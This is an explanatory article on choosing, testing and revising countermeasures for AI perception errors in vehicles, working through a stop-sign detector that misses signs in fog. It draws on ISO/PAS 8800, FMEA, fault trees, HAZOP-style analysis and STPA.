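# From safety analysis to countermeasures for AI errors: choosing measures, testing whether they work, and changing them

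## AI errors, their causes, and the measures taken against them

An AI error is an output of an AI system that departs from what is correct or required. For example, a program that reads X-ray images may overlook a fracture, or a car's camera system may fail to report a stop sign. Where such errors could injure people, engineers carry out a safety analysis to determine which errors the system can make, what causes them and what harm could follow. The analysis alone does not make the system safer. Someone must turn its findings into measures, which are anything that prevents an error or limits its effects, and then show that those measures work.

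Written guidance on choosing, testing and changing measures against AI errors in cars has existed since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Engineers usually cite it as ISO/PAS 8800. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. ISO sells the text for 227 Swiss francs.

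### One missed sign, link by link

A self-driving car may detect stop signs with a machine-learning model trained on tens of thousands of road images, very few of which show fog. That shortage is the cause (standards also say "root cause") of the model's poor recognition of signs in fog. The poor recognition is a functional insufficiency, a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can produce errors although nothing is broken. Nobody notices it on a clear day, but in fog the detector fails to report a stop sign. This omission is the error, and the fog is the triggering condition, a circumstance in operation that makes the insufficiency show as an error. If nothing else in the car makes up for the omission, the car drives into the junction without stopping and may hurt someone who is crossing. Entering the junction without stopping is the hazard. *Artificial intelligence —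 Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm".

Adding more images alone does not fix a model's errors. According to ISO/IEC, a model makes errors where its training data leaves out important cases, and adding examples of familiar cases can even make it less accurate on rare ones by reducing their relative weight. For example, ten thousand more pictures of signs in sunshine would not help a model recognise signs in fog, and might make it slightly worse at doing so.

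Engineers can intervene at several points between the cause of an error and the harm it might do. Prevention makes the error rarer by acting on its cause. For example, the developers can collect foggy images, or produce artificial ones, and retrain the model. Mitigation keeps an error from causing harm when it does occur. A car with a digital map of stop signs could brake even where the detector reports nothing. Driving more slowly in fog shortens the braking distance, so the car may still stop in time after a late detection. Some measures don't fit neatly into either category. If the manufacturer bars the car from driving in dense fog, missed signs become rarer, but the model is as weak as before. This restriction changes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to operate, such as road types, weather and speeds.

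Measures also differ in when they act. Development measures, such as new training data or a changed model, come before release. Operation measures, such as a monitor, a second sensor or a speed limit, act while the system runs. IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, sets an order of preference that ISO/IEC repeat: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. There is good reason to start with design, because operation measures can fail. A map, for example, may not show a stop sign that workers put up last week. But development measures alone are unlikely to be enough, because training data can't cover every condition, such as every kind of fog.

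### Broken parts, faulty code and models that run as built

A car can also miss a stop sign for reasons unrelated to training. A memory cell may fail and corrupt the image, which is a random hardware failure. Or a programmer may have swapped two coordinates, so that the car places a correctly recognised sign on the wrong road. This is a systematic failure, which occurs every time its cause is present and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing or the procedures. According to ISO/IEC, engineers were mainly concerned with random failures when they built safety functions from hardware alone, and turned their attention to systematic failures as the use of software spread.

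The sign missed in fog does not fit this scheme well, because the hardware works and no line of code is faulty. In machine learning, data determines much of the behaviour that a written specification would otherwise define, so the problem lies in the data. ISO/IEC extend the list of known measures against systematic failures to cover such errors. The car industry instead has a separate standard for weaknesses of this kind.

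ISO 26262 covers risks from malfunctions, including hardware failures and faulty code. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from functional insufficiencies or from misuse that the maker could have foreseen. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds of risk in AI systems. In its introduction, ISO describes it as tailoring ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and extending ISO 21448 for AI systems with insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 does not apply to this controller because it can work without information about the surrounding traffic.

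The division matters because a component can look harmless under one standard and hazardous under another. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard by its severity, how likely the driving situation is and how well a driver can control the outcome. They then assign a safety integrity level from A to D or, below these, "quality management" (QM), which brings no special safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026), applies this method to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. If the perception software wrongly classes a road as suitable, the feature can switch on where somebody still needs to steer. This hazard was rated QM because the driver stays responsible throughout. A SOTIF analysis of the same hazard rated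 severity 2 out of 3 (severe injuries, survival probable) and controllability 2 out of 3, and ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk after such a result. One possible cause the engineers found was a hidden flaw in what the model had learned.

In this desk exercise, Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk exceeds the limit, so their case is not evidence of how often such gaps occur on the road. But it does show that an AI component with a clean result under ISO 26262 may still need measures.

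### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the task

Four clauses of the document cover most of this subject, according to the contents list that ISO makes public. Clause 13 covers the safety analysis of the AI system. Part of it concerns analysis based on test results, so engineers cannot finish the analysis before testing starts. Clause 10 covers choosing AI technologies and measures in the architecture and in development. Clause 11 concerns data and includes a safety analysis of the dataset itself. Clause 14 covers operation: technical safety measures, guidance for safe use, the collection of data from the field, and retraining with new validation and approval. The draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has an annex whose headings include measures such as redundant architectures, robust training, artificial additions to the data and monitoring of the environment.

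In the fog case, the dataset analysis in clause 11 covers the shortage of images, and clause 13 covers the resulting poor recognition. Clause 10 covers changes to the model or its training, and clause 14 covers a restriction on driving in fog after release. Engineers don't have to work through the clauses in that order.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for BSI, the British standards body, restates many of the requirements. Developers have to define enough measures to make the AI components meet their safety requirements and to reduce the risk from the components' errors. They also have to argue that the chosen combination of measures is effective. Their requirements for a dataset have to include countermeasures against its insufficiencies. If the AI system meets its safety requirements only under some conditions, developers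 have to report this to the people responsible for the larger system around it, who can then add measures. For example, a car maker may well find it easier to fit a second sensor than to remove the last weakness of a camera model through training.

The document offers principles for an assurance argument, a structured case that links evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough, but each project has to build its own. It gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low level of remaining risk. ISO explains in the introduction that this is not possible because AI has such a wide range of applications, each with its own safety requirements, and because the state of the art changes so fast. This reason has some merit, since an error rate that suits a stop-sign detector would be meaningless for an engine controller. However, every manufacturer then has to derive and defend its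 own limit, and two manufacturers with similar cars may arrive at different ones. The document also leaves the vehicle-level analysis of hazards and risks to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

### Where the documents stand in October 2026

Little of this guidance is settled. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised", and on 7 October 2026 it added two projects for full International Standards to its work programme: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 is meant to apply to any AI technology, and later parts are to refine it for particular methods such as machine learning. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which dates from 2024, lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, whereas the scope of the new series refers only to risk "due to AI errors". Since June 2026, ISO has also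 been preparing a technical report that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083), published in April 2025, is a companion document for self-driving cars. It covers only automation levels 3 and 4, where the system does the driving under set conditions; at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. One annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. ISO has listed ISO/TS 5083 for revision too, since December 2025.

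The cross-industry technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 was published in January 2024 and is still listed as current in the ISO/IEC catalogue. It is informative rather than binding. The certification company Nemko describes it as a foundation for its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to the German standards body DIN's project entry, part 1 is to contain requirements that engineers would use together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 is to give guidance, and part 3 examples. Part 3 has not yet been published; the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

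### The stop-sign detector

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, uses the example of a detector that finds traffic signs in a self-driving car's video, and follows it through most of the development process. Software first cleans up each camera image. It may reject an image that is too dark or noisy, and the car can then go into a safe state. The model draws a box around each object it detects and labels it with a type of sign. The results go into a database of objects around the car, along with data from other sources, and a decision component acts on its contents.

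The requirements start from the vehicle and work down to the model. Engineers first determine how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles they can accept (Hawkins gives no figure). From the number of stop signs that a car meets over such a distance they obtain the permissible chance of missing any single one. The camera delivers many frames of every sign, so they also need to know how many detections the decision component requires, and how far ahead the car has to start braking at top speed on a bad road. Three requirements come out of this:

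- The detector shall report a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it shall not report one. The wording is awkward, but the figure of 99% per frame seems to mean that at least 99 frames in 100 must be free of false reports. A car that brakes for no reason invites a rear-end collision.
- It shall place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

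A per-frame detection rate of 95% doesn't show whether a detector misses some signs entirely. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs and the camera takes 50 frames of each (fictitious numbers). If the detector fails in two or three frames of every sign, the failures do no harm because it still detects the sign in dozens of other frames. But it also reaches 95% if it detects 19 signs in every frame and misses the twentieth, which stands in fog, in all 50.

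For the model itself Hawkins turns the three requirements into a single one: a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The metric takes some unpacking. To decide whether a box is right, testers compare it with a box that a person has drawn around the sign, and divide the area where the boxes overlap by the area that they cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union. If it exceeds a chosen value, often 0.5, the detection counts as correct. Two shares then describe the results:

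precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all signs actually present

There is a trade-off between precision and recall. The model gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose the minimum score at which a box counts. In a fictitious example with 100 real signs, a detector with a strict cut-off might produce 80 boxes, 79 of them correct, which gives a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.79. With a looser cut-off, it might produce 120 boxes, 96 of them correct, which lowers precision to 0.80 and raises recall to 0.96. Average precision covers the whole range of cut-offs and is the area under the curve of precision p plotted against recall r, ∫ p(r) dr from 0 to 1. mAP is the mean of average precision over all types of sign. When the stop sign is the only type considered, mAP equals its average precision.

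Two detectors can both have an mAP of 0.90 even if one misses more signs and the other raises more false alarms, so the value does not mean that a detector finds 90% of signs. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three vehicle-level requirements. For position, he wants developers to calculate distances from the video and show that a box bad enough to violate the mAP limit is also more than 1.2 metres out. For safety, it seems more important that no box more than 1.2 metres out counts as correct.

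The detector also has to keep its mAP of 0.90 when conditions change, which closes the loophole of the twentieth sign, at least if testers report each condition separately. Hawkins lists six features, and calls the list simplified:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
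| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

These make 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins wants training data for every one that can occur. His dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 sign classes, or roughly 1,200 images per class. Even if some combinations can't occur (glare in dense fog, perhaps), the average class has too few images to cover the rest once each, let alone often enough to learn from. Foggy images are therefore likely to be scarce in data from ordinary driving. The developers in the example fill gaps with artificial rain, glare and fog. Hawkins also tests the finished model in simulated haze, because fog is especially hard for this car's sensor.

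### From finding to measure and back

ISO/IEC describe risk control as a repeated process in which engineers assess the risk, reduce it and assess it again until it is tolerable. For an AI error, they first look for the cause, because different causes need different remedies. A detector may miss signs in fog because it was trained on too few foggy images, or because its camera lens mists over. The engineers then choose a measure, such as new training images combined with a map of known stop signs, and set a target for it. They derive the target from an acceptance criterion, which is the limit on risk or failure rate below which they judge the system safe enough.

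Suppose cars pass 1,000 stop signs in fog, the detector misses 50 of them, and the map makes up for 40 of those misses (fictitious counts again). The map's diagnostic coverage, the share of relevant errors that an operation measure detects or corrects, is then 80%. The residual error rate, the rate of errors left after all measures have acted, is 10 in 1,000. Tests have to establish whether such figures are real. Somebody then has to judge in the assurance argument whether the measures together meet the criterion.

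The manufacturer has to keep monitoring the cars after release, because fog on the road may differ from fog in the test images. If too many signs still go unreported, the engineers change a measure, but the change can cause new errors. For example, a detector retrained for fog may miss signs at dusk that it used to find. A case that the system handled correctly before a change but gets wrong afterward is called a regression. To find regressions, the engineers have to repeat tests that the old model passed.

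## Tracing an error to its cause

Before engineers can choose a measure for a missed stop sign, they need to know why the detector missed it. "The specification for the training images set no minimum for images taken in fog" is a better explanation than "poor detection in fog", which only restates the error, because someone can change the specification.

### What goes into the record

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses the same chain as the previous section, from cause through insufficiency and triggering condition to error. Burton counts limitations of both the model's architecture and the training data as causes. The record should have a separate column for each link. An engineer who writes "fog" under "cause" has recorded the triggering condition, which nobody can change, instead of the cause.

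Older safety-analysis methods offer a template for recording errors. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. Their analysis uses six headings: guide word, deviation, possible causes, effects, detection and protection, and justification or design recommendations. For a machine-learning component, it seems sensible to add the insufficiency, the evidence for the cause, and the name of someone who can act on it. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, also want reviewers to be able to trace each entry to the reasoning behind it.

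Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, distinguish between causes in "nurture" (biased data, too little training, poor labels) and causes in "nature" (properties of neural networks themselves, such as their lack of causal reasoning). Better data or training can often fix a nurture problem, but the people responsible for the rest of the car may have to deal with a nature problem, so the record should show which kind it is.

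### FMEA and Burton's table

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one part of a system at a time, list the ways it can go wrong, and work out the causes and effects of each. In the stop-sign detector, the software that cleans up the images might reject a usable one. The model might miss a sign, confuse it with another type, put it in the wrong place, or report one that doesn't exist. Engineers often score the failures to rank them, and these scores matter when they choose between measures.

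Burton works through a similar analysis for a detector of pedestrians. Three of his rows, slightly reworded, look like this:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Development measure (metric) | Operation measure (metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Under-specification, lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of the operational design domain) | Comparison with other sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
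| False report of a pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Shift away from the training conditions | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (diagnostic coverage) |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Overconfidence from uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling (remaining error rate, remaining accuracy rate) | None |

The missed pedestrian is the closest match to the missed stop sign. The detector misses the pedestrian because it lacks generalisation, the ability to handle images unlike those it learned from. It lacks this ability because nobody specified the full variety of pedestrians and conditions (under-specification), and because people can check its behaviour on only a small fraction of the cases it will meet (a lack of scalable oversight). A balanced training set addresses this lack of generalisation, and a second sensor, such as radar, can catch some of the remaining misses.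 In the row on wrong classes, temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant so that about 80% of the objects reported with a confidence of 0.8 are classified correctly.

"Coverage of the operational design domain" shows that the dataset contains foggy images, but not that the detector has improved in fog, so engineers also need a miss rate. "Under-specification" is too vague to act on. The entry for the stop sign should name the document and the gap in it, for example a data specification that requires 1,200 stop signs but doesn't state how many should be in fog.

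Engineers using FMEA tend to overlook combinations of failures because they examine one part at a time. If the detector misses a sign and the map lacks the same sign, the two problems go in separate rows of the table, where each may look tolerable.

### Fault trees

In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from the accident and work backwards. They put the accident, "the car enters the junction without stopping", at the top of the tree. Under it, an OR gate joins the events that could each cause it: the database of surrounding objects contains no stop sign, the decision component doesn't act on the sign, or the brakes fail. The database lacks the sign only if the detector doesn't report it *and* the map doesn't show it, so these two events go under an AND gate. The detector may fail to report the sign because the clean-up software rejected the image, because the model drew no box, or because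 it drew a box with confidence below the cut-off.

The tree also supports arithmetic. If two events under an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(no sign in the database) = P(detector misses it) × P(map lacks it)

In the previous section's fictitious count, the detector missed 5% of signs in fog and the map failed to make up for 20% of those misses, so both failed for 1% of signs, or 10 in 1,000. But the map may lack the very signs that are hard to detect. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, point out that maps may be out of date where stop signs appear unexpectedly, such as at construction sites. If such signs are also smaller or dirtier than permanent ones, the two failures will occur together more often, and multiplying the map's average failure rate by the detector's will give a figure that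 is too low.

A fault tree shows how failures combine to cause an error, and here it has identified the confidence cut-off as a possible cause. It does little to explain why the model drew no box. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL-STPA* that fault trees and FMEA rely on modules that engineers can examine separately. A neural network's layers are not modules of this kind, since no single layer is responsible for handling fog.

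### Guide words: the HILLS method

Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to search for hazards. A team of experts combines guide words such as "no", "less" or "early" with each step of a process to identify possible deviations (for example, "no coolant flow"), then considers what would happen. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to machine learning under the name HILLS and tried it on an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock.

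HILLS divides the safety analysis into three levels: the system as a whole, the machine-learning lifecycle (collecting data, labelling, setting up the training) and the inside of the model. Qi and colleagues added guide words, including "wrong", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data).

The lifecycle level is the most useful one for the stop sign. "Less" plus "data collection" suggests that the training set contains too few foggy images. "Wrong" plus "labelling" suggests that annotators left fog-covered signs unmarked, so the model learned to treat them as background. "Incapable" plus "labelling" could mean that the sign doesn't show up in the image at all. Inside the model, a badly chosen pooling layer, which shrinks the image as it passes through the network, could discard the few pixels that a distant sign occupies.

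The method produces many candidate causes, but engineers can't use it to determine which of them are at work or how often. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause. Some of their entries also need to be more precise. They propose checking the labels to counter labelling mistakes, which acts on the cause. But they also propose keeping the classifier's reliability on critical objects above some value X, which sets a target but doesn't specify how to reach it.

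### STPA and its version for reinforcement learning

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control and not as chains of broken parts. Engineers define the losses that they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, look for scenarios that lead to these actions, and derive safety requirements. For a car approaching a junction, the control action is the command to brake. It can be unsafe in four ways:

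- The car doesn't brake although there is a stop sign.
- It brakes although there is none.
- It brakes too late.
- It starts to brake and then stops braking too soon, perhaps because the detector lost the sign for a few frames.

The last two are easy to overlook in a list of component errors, since the detector does find the sign at some point. Stefanakos and colleagues likewise found that many of the hazards in their mammography robot came from timing mismatches, premature actions and misread system states, while all components worked. STPA therefore helps engineers define the error properly, as the detector's failure to report the sign before the car comes within its stopping distance, or to keep reporting it. It does not explain why the network fails, because the control diagram shows the network as a single box.

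Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a model often controls a machine directly, so it has no separate perception and planning modules to diagram. The researchers instead divided the mission into phases, tested the model on each phase under increasing disturbance, and planned changes to the training based on the failures. In their example, a simulated delivery drone flies around a tree in one phase of its mission. It succeeded in 100% of flights in still air, 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18.

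They concluded that the training had included too little wind, and added training stages for each wind level. They may well be right, but they left the retraining results to a later paper and write that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures, with limited insight into causes. They also judged the drone safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second in conditions close to its training. That seems generous, because one flight in twenty failed at this wind speed and the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres even in still air.

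### Starting from the failures in a test

All four techniques depend on what the experts can think of. Test failures aren't limited in this way, so Burton wants engineers to combine both approaches. To find these failures, engineers need labelled test images, because a missed object, such as a traffic sign, leaves no trace while the system runs, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes.

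Suppose the detector passes 18,200 stop signs in a test and misses 40 of them (all counts in this example are invented). The miss rate is 0.22%, which may look unremarkable. The engineers then group the signs by weather:

| Weather | Signs | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Everything else | 18,000 | 20 | 0.11% |

About 1% of the signs stood in fog, but they account for half of the misses. The miss rate in fog is 90 times as high as outside it. Both rates are uncertain because there are so few misses, but chance can hardly explain a gap this large. Statistical intervals show how uncertain the rates are.

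It is still too early to blame the fog, because foggy drives may differ from other drives in several ways. Fog often forms around dawn, for instance, so the engineers should split both groups by light. Say 80 of the foggy signs were in half-light and the detector missed 16 of them (20%), while it missed 4 of the 120 in full daylight (3.3%). In other weather, it missed 10 of 1,000 in half-light (1%) and 10 of 17,000 in daylight (0.06%). The miss rate is far higher in fog in both kinds of light, so half-light can't be the whole explanation, although it also raises the miss rate considerably.

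Real datasets can rarely be split this cleanly. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) compares a laser-based detector in rain and in clear weather. It leaves out all night scenes so that the two groups don't also differ in lighting, but they still differ in location and traffic. The "rain" label also doesn't distinguish between light rain, heavy rain and a road that was merely wet.

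Splitting the data too finely is also risky. Hawkins's six features yield 1,728 combinations, and an engineer who compares hundreds of small groups will find some that look terrible by chance. The engineer should therefore treat a problem in one group as a hypothesis until new data confirm it.

### What researchers have measured

Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, carried out this kind of grouping on a very large scale. They work at Qualcomm and tested a system that combines a camera with a laser scanner (LiDAR) on 221,068 driving sequences, more than 2,500 hours in total. Human annotators checked which signs were really there. Overall the system missed 0.49% of them. A selection of the results by condition:

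| Condition | Sequences | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |
| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 0.27% |
| Urban roads | 95,806 | 0.32% |
| Highways | 55,819 | 1.16% |
| Day | 145,412 | 0.67% |
| Night | 63,641 | 0.17% |

The miss rate was highest in fog, but it was only 1.4 times the rate in clear weather, compared with 90 times in the invented example. The difference between highways and urban roads was much larger, and an engineer who had grouped the misses by weather alone would have overlooked it.

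Lazar and colleagues attribute much of this to speed. A slower car records more images of each sign, which gives the system more chances to find it, and people drive slowly in cities and in snow. This is plausible and would explain why the system did better in heavy snow than in sunshine. But they give no miss rates by speed, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Comparing miss rates for highway and urban signs passed at the same speed would test it.

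Another reason for caution about the low figure for night is that annotators find distant signs harder to verify in the dark, and a sign that nobody labelled can't count as missed. The true rate may therefore be higher, as Lazar and colleagues say. On the other hand, traffic signs have a reflective coating that shines in the headlights, which should make them easier to find at night. This may partly explain why *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), which studied vehicle detection, found instead that performance was most unstable at night. Engineers can't simply reuse a ranking of dangerous conditions from a system that detects different objects.

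An experiment can avoid the problem of conditions that occur together. Vassilev and colleagues, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, let a simulated car approach a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They varied cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun in three steps each, and combined them with four degrees of obstruction, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A further 1,056 scenarios covered more extreme settings. Five detection models looked for the sign, and their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance. They calculated this distance as

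stopping distance = s × r ÷ 3.6 + s² ÷ (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second it comes to about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

Fog density and the height of the sun had the greatest influence. Denser fog lowered confidence at every degree of obstruction, and the models disagreed most when dense fog and darkness occurred together. Obstruction alone could also keep confidence low. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, average confidence was practically zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 14 metres away.

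The researchers could change one setting and hold the rest fixed, so they can attribute a difference in results to that setting with some confidence. But the fog was computer-generated, and the models had learned from a general collection of photographs, not driving data. A few tests with a real car showed effects in the same direction. The pass mark was also lenient in rain, because the researchers used the stopping distance for dry roads throughout. The experiment is good evidence that fog and low light deserve attention, but a manufacturer can't use it to estimate how many signs its own car will miss.

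### Telling rival causes apart

Even if the engineers are sure that fog triggers the misses, they don't yet know the cause. At least three explanations fit the 20 missed signs. The training set may contain too few foggy images, the labels of the foggy images may be wrong, or the camera may be unable to resolve a sign in fog. To tell them apart, the engineers need tests for which the explanations predict different results:

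| Test | Too few foggy images | Wrong training labels | Camera can't resolve the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| People search the missed images for the sign | They find it | They find it | They don't find it |
| Engineers add haze to clear images until the model fails | People still see the sign | People still see the sign | People lose it at about the same point |
| Engineers retrain with corrected labels only | Little change | Fewer misses | Little change |
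| Engineers retrain with more foggy images, correctly labelled | Fewer misses | Perhaps fewer misses | Little change |

Asking people to find the sign is the easiest test and should come first. They should see the same images as the model, at the same resolution, mixed with foggy images that contain no sign, so they can't just guess. If they find the sign in 16 of the 20 images, the camera alone can explain at most four misses. The same session may also reveal mistakes in the test labels. If an image never contained a stop sign, the detector was right and the image no longer counts as a miss.

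Artificial haze has the advantage that nothing else changes: the sign, the road and the light stay the same. The usual method mixes each pixel with the brightness of the fog:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog brightness, with t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object in metres and β is the density of the fog. If a model finds the sign in the clear image but misses it in the hazy one, haze alone can cause the error, without dawn or a country road.

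The formula also gives a rough idea of what a camera can achieve. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, β is about 0.06. At the 80 metres in Hawkins's requirement, t is less than 0.01, so the sign keeps under 1% of its contrast, or about two levels in an image with 256 levels of brightness. Training on foggy images is unlikely to make detection dependable under these conditions, however many images are used. At 25 metres, however, the sign keeps 22% of its contrast, and a well-trained model should have a chance of detecting it. The 20 misses may therefore have different causes depending on the distance. If so, the record needs more than one row.

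Retraining is the most direct test of whether images were missing, but it needs a control. If the engineers add 2,000 foggy images and the misses fall, the improvement could come from the fog or from the extra data. They should train a second model with 2,000 additional clear images and compare the two on real foggy images that are new to both. They should also repeat each training run a few times, because the results vary with the random starting point.

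*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) describes experiments on detecting objects in artificial fog. In very heavy fog, a model trained for that density found more objects than one trained on clear images, so a lack of suitable data had been part of the problem. But models trained on light or moderate fog sometimes did as well as or better than those trained only on very heavy fog. The paper's explanation is that extreme fog destroys so much of the image that special training can help only a little. This pattern would be expected if missing training data caused most errors in moderate fog and the camera's limits caused most errors in dense fog.

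Another possible cause in the fault tree was the confidence cut-off. The model may draw a box around the foggy sign but with a confidence of 0.3, so the software discards it. Engineers can check this within minutes by looking at the discarded boxes. This is a realistic possibility. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a single cut-off for all weather failed to keep misses below 20% in fog, although separate cut-offs for each type of weather did. The separate cut-offs also produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the conditions, so finding the right cause doesn't guarantee an attractive remedy.

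### Heat maps and data attribution

Inspecting the model may not reveal the cause of an error, though engineers often hope it will. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Qi and colleagues recommend explanation tools like this for finding the layers that contributed to a wrong result. Suppose a heat map shows that, in fog, the model responds to the pole and not to the red octagon. This fits all three explanations. The model may have seen too few octagons in fog, it may have learned from bad labels, or the octagon may have no contrast left.

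Burton objects more generally that such tools don't necessarily measure a property that leads to errors, so they can complement other evidence but not replace it. A heat map is most useful as a source of ideas for experiments. If the pole seems to matter, engineers can erase it from the image and see whether the output changes.

Data attribution means estimating which training examples produced an output. The influence of an image is the difference between the model's output with and without that image in the training set. To calculate it exactly for Hawkins's dataset, engineers would have to train the model about 52,000 times, leaving out a different image each time. Practical methods use approximations, which can be poor for large neural networks.

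A more basic problem with using attribution for the missed sign is that it ranks only images in the training set, while the suspected cause is that certain images are absent from it. Attribution is better suited to finding wrong labels. If the images with the most influence on a miss turn out to be foggy scenes with unlabeled stop signs, someone should check the labels of all foggy images.

### Signs that a cause was guessed

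A reviewer can often recognise a guess from the record alone. Giving "insufficient robustness" as the cause of a missed sign, for example, only renames the error. It is also suspicious if every row lists the same cause, usually "more data needed", or if the cause matches the remedy the team had already planned. A record with no rival explanation suggests that nobody looked for one. Probably the most revealing question to ask the engineers is which test result would have made them abandon their explanation, because if they can't name one, they haven't tested it.

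A successful repair may not show what caused the error. Suppose the team adds foggy images, corrects labels and lowers the cut-off in a single update, and the misses in fog fall from 20 to 5. Any of the three changes may have caused the improvement. If the lower cut-off later causes too many false alarms, the team won't know whether it is safe to raise the cut-off again.

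## Choosing measures for a known cause

A safety analysis of a stop-sign detector can produce hundreds of findings, more than any team can work on at once. Engineers therefore rank the findings, choose measures for the most urgent ones, and write down what each measure must achieve.

### Which findings come first

In FMEA, engineers give each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, with 10 for a danger to life. Occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how likely the planned tests and inspections are to find the problem in time, from 1 if they almost certainly will to 10 if they almost certainly won't. It doesn't measure whether the car detects a sign.

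For decades engineers multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and started with the highest. In an invented example, the detector misses stop signs in fog, which the team scores 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The dashboard also sometimes shows the wrong symbol for a parking sign, which the team scores 3, 6 and 6. Both products are 108, although the missed stop sign can kill someone and the wrong symbol is a nuisance. The product is misleading because it gives detection the same weight as severity. Multiplying also treats the scores as amounts when they are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

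The FMEA manual of the American car industry's Automotive Industry Action Group, AIAG (2008), already suggested not using the risk priority number as the primary means of assessing risk. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older practice also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. In June 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, released a joint handbook that replaced the number with Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, has since added the same method.

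Engineers look up Action Priority in a table instead of calculating it with a formula. The scores for severity, occurrence and detection together give a rating of High, Medium or Low, with severity weighted most and detection least. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) condenses the table into a small matrix, in which scores of 9, 4 and 3, in that order, give High, while 3, 6 and 6 give Low. For a High rating, the team must either act or explain in writing why the existing measures are enough. For a Medium rating it should do one of these, and for a Low rating it need not do either.

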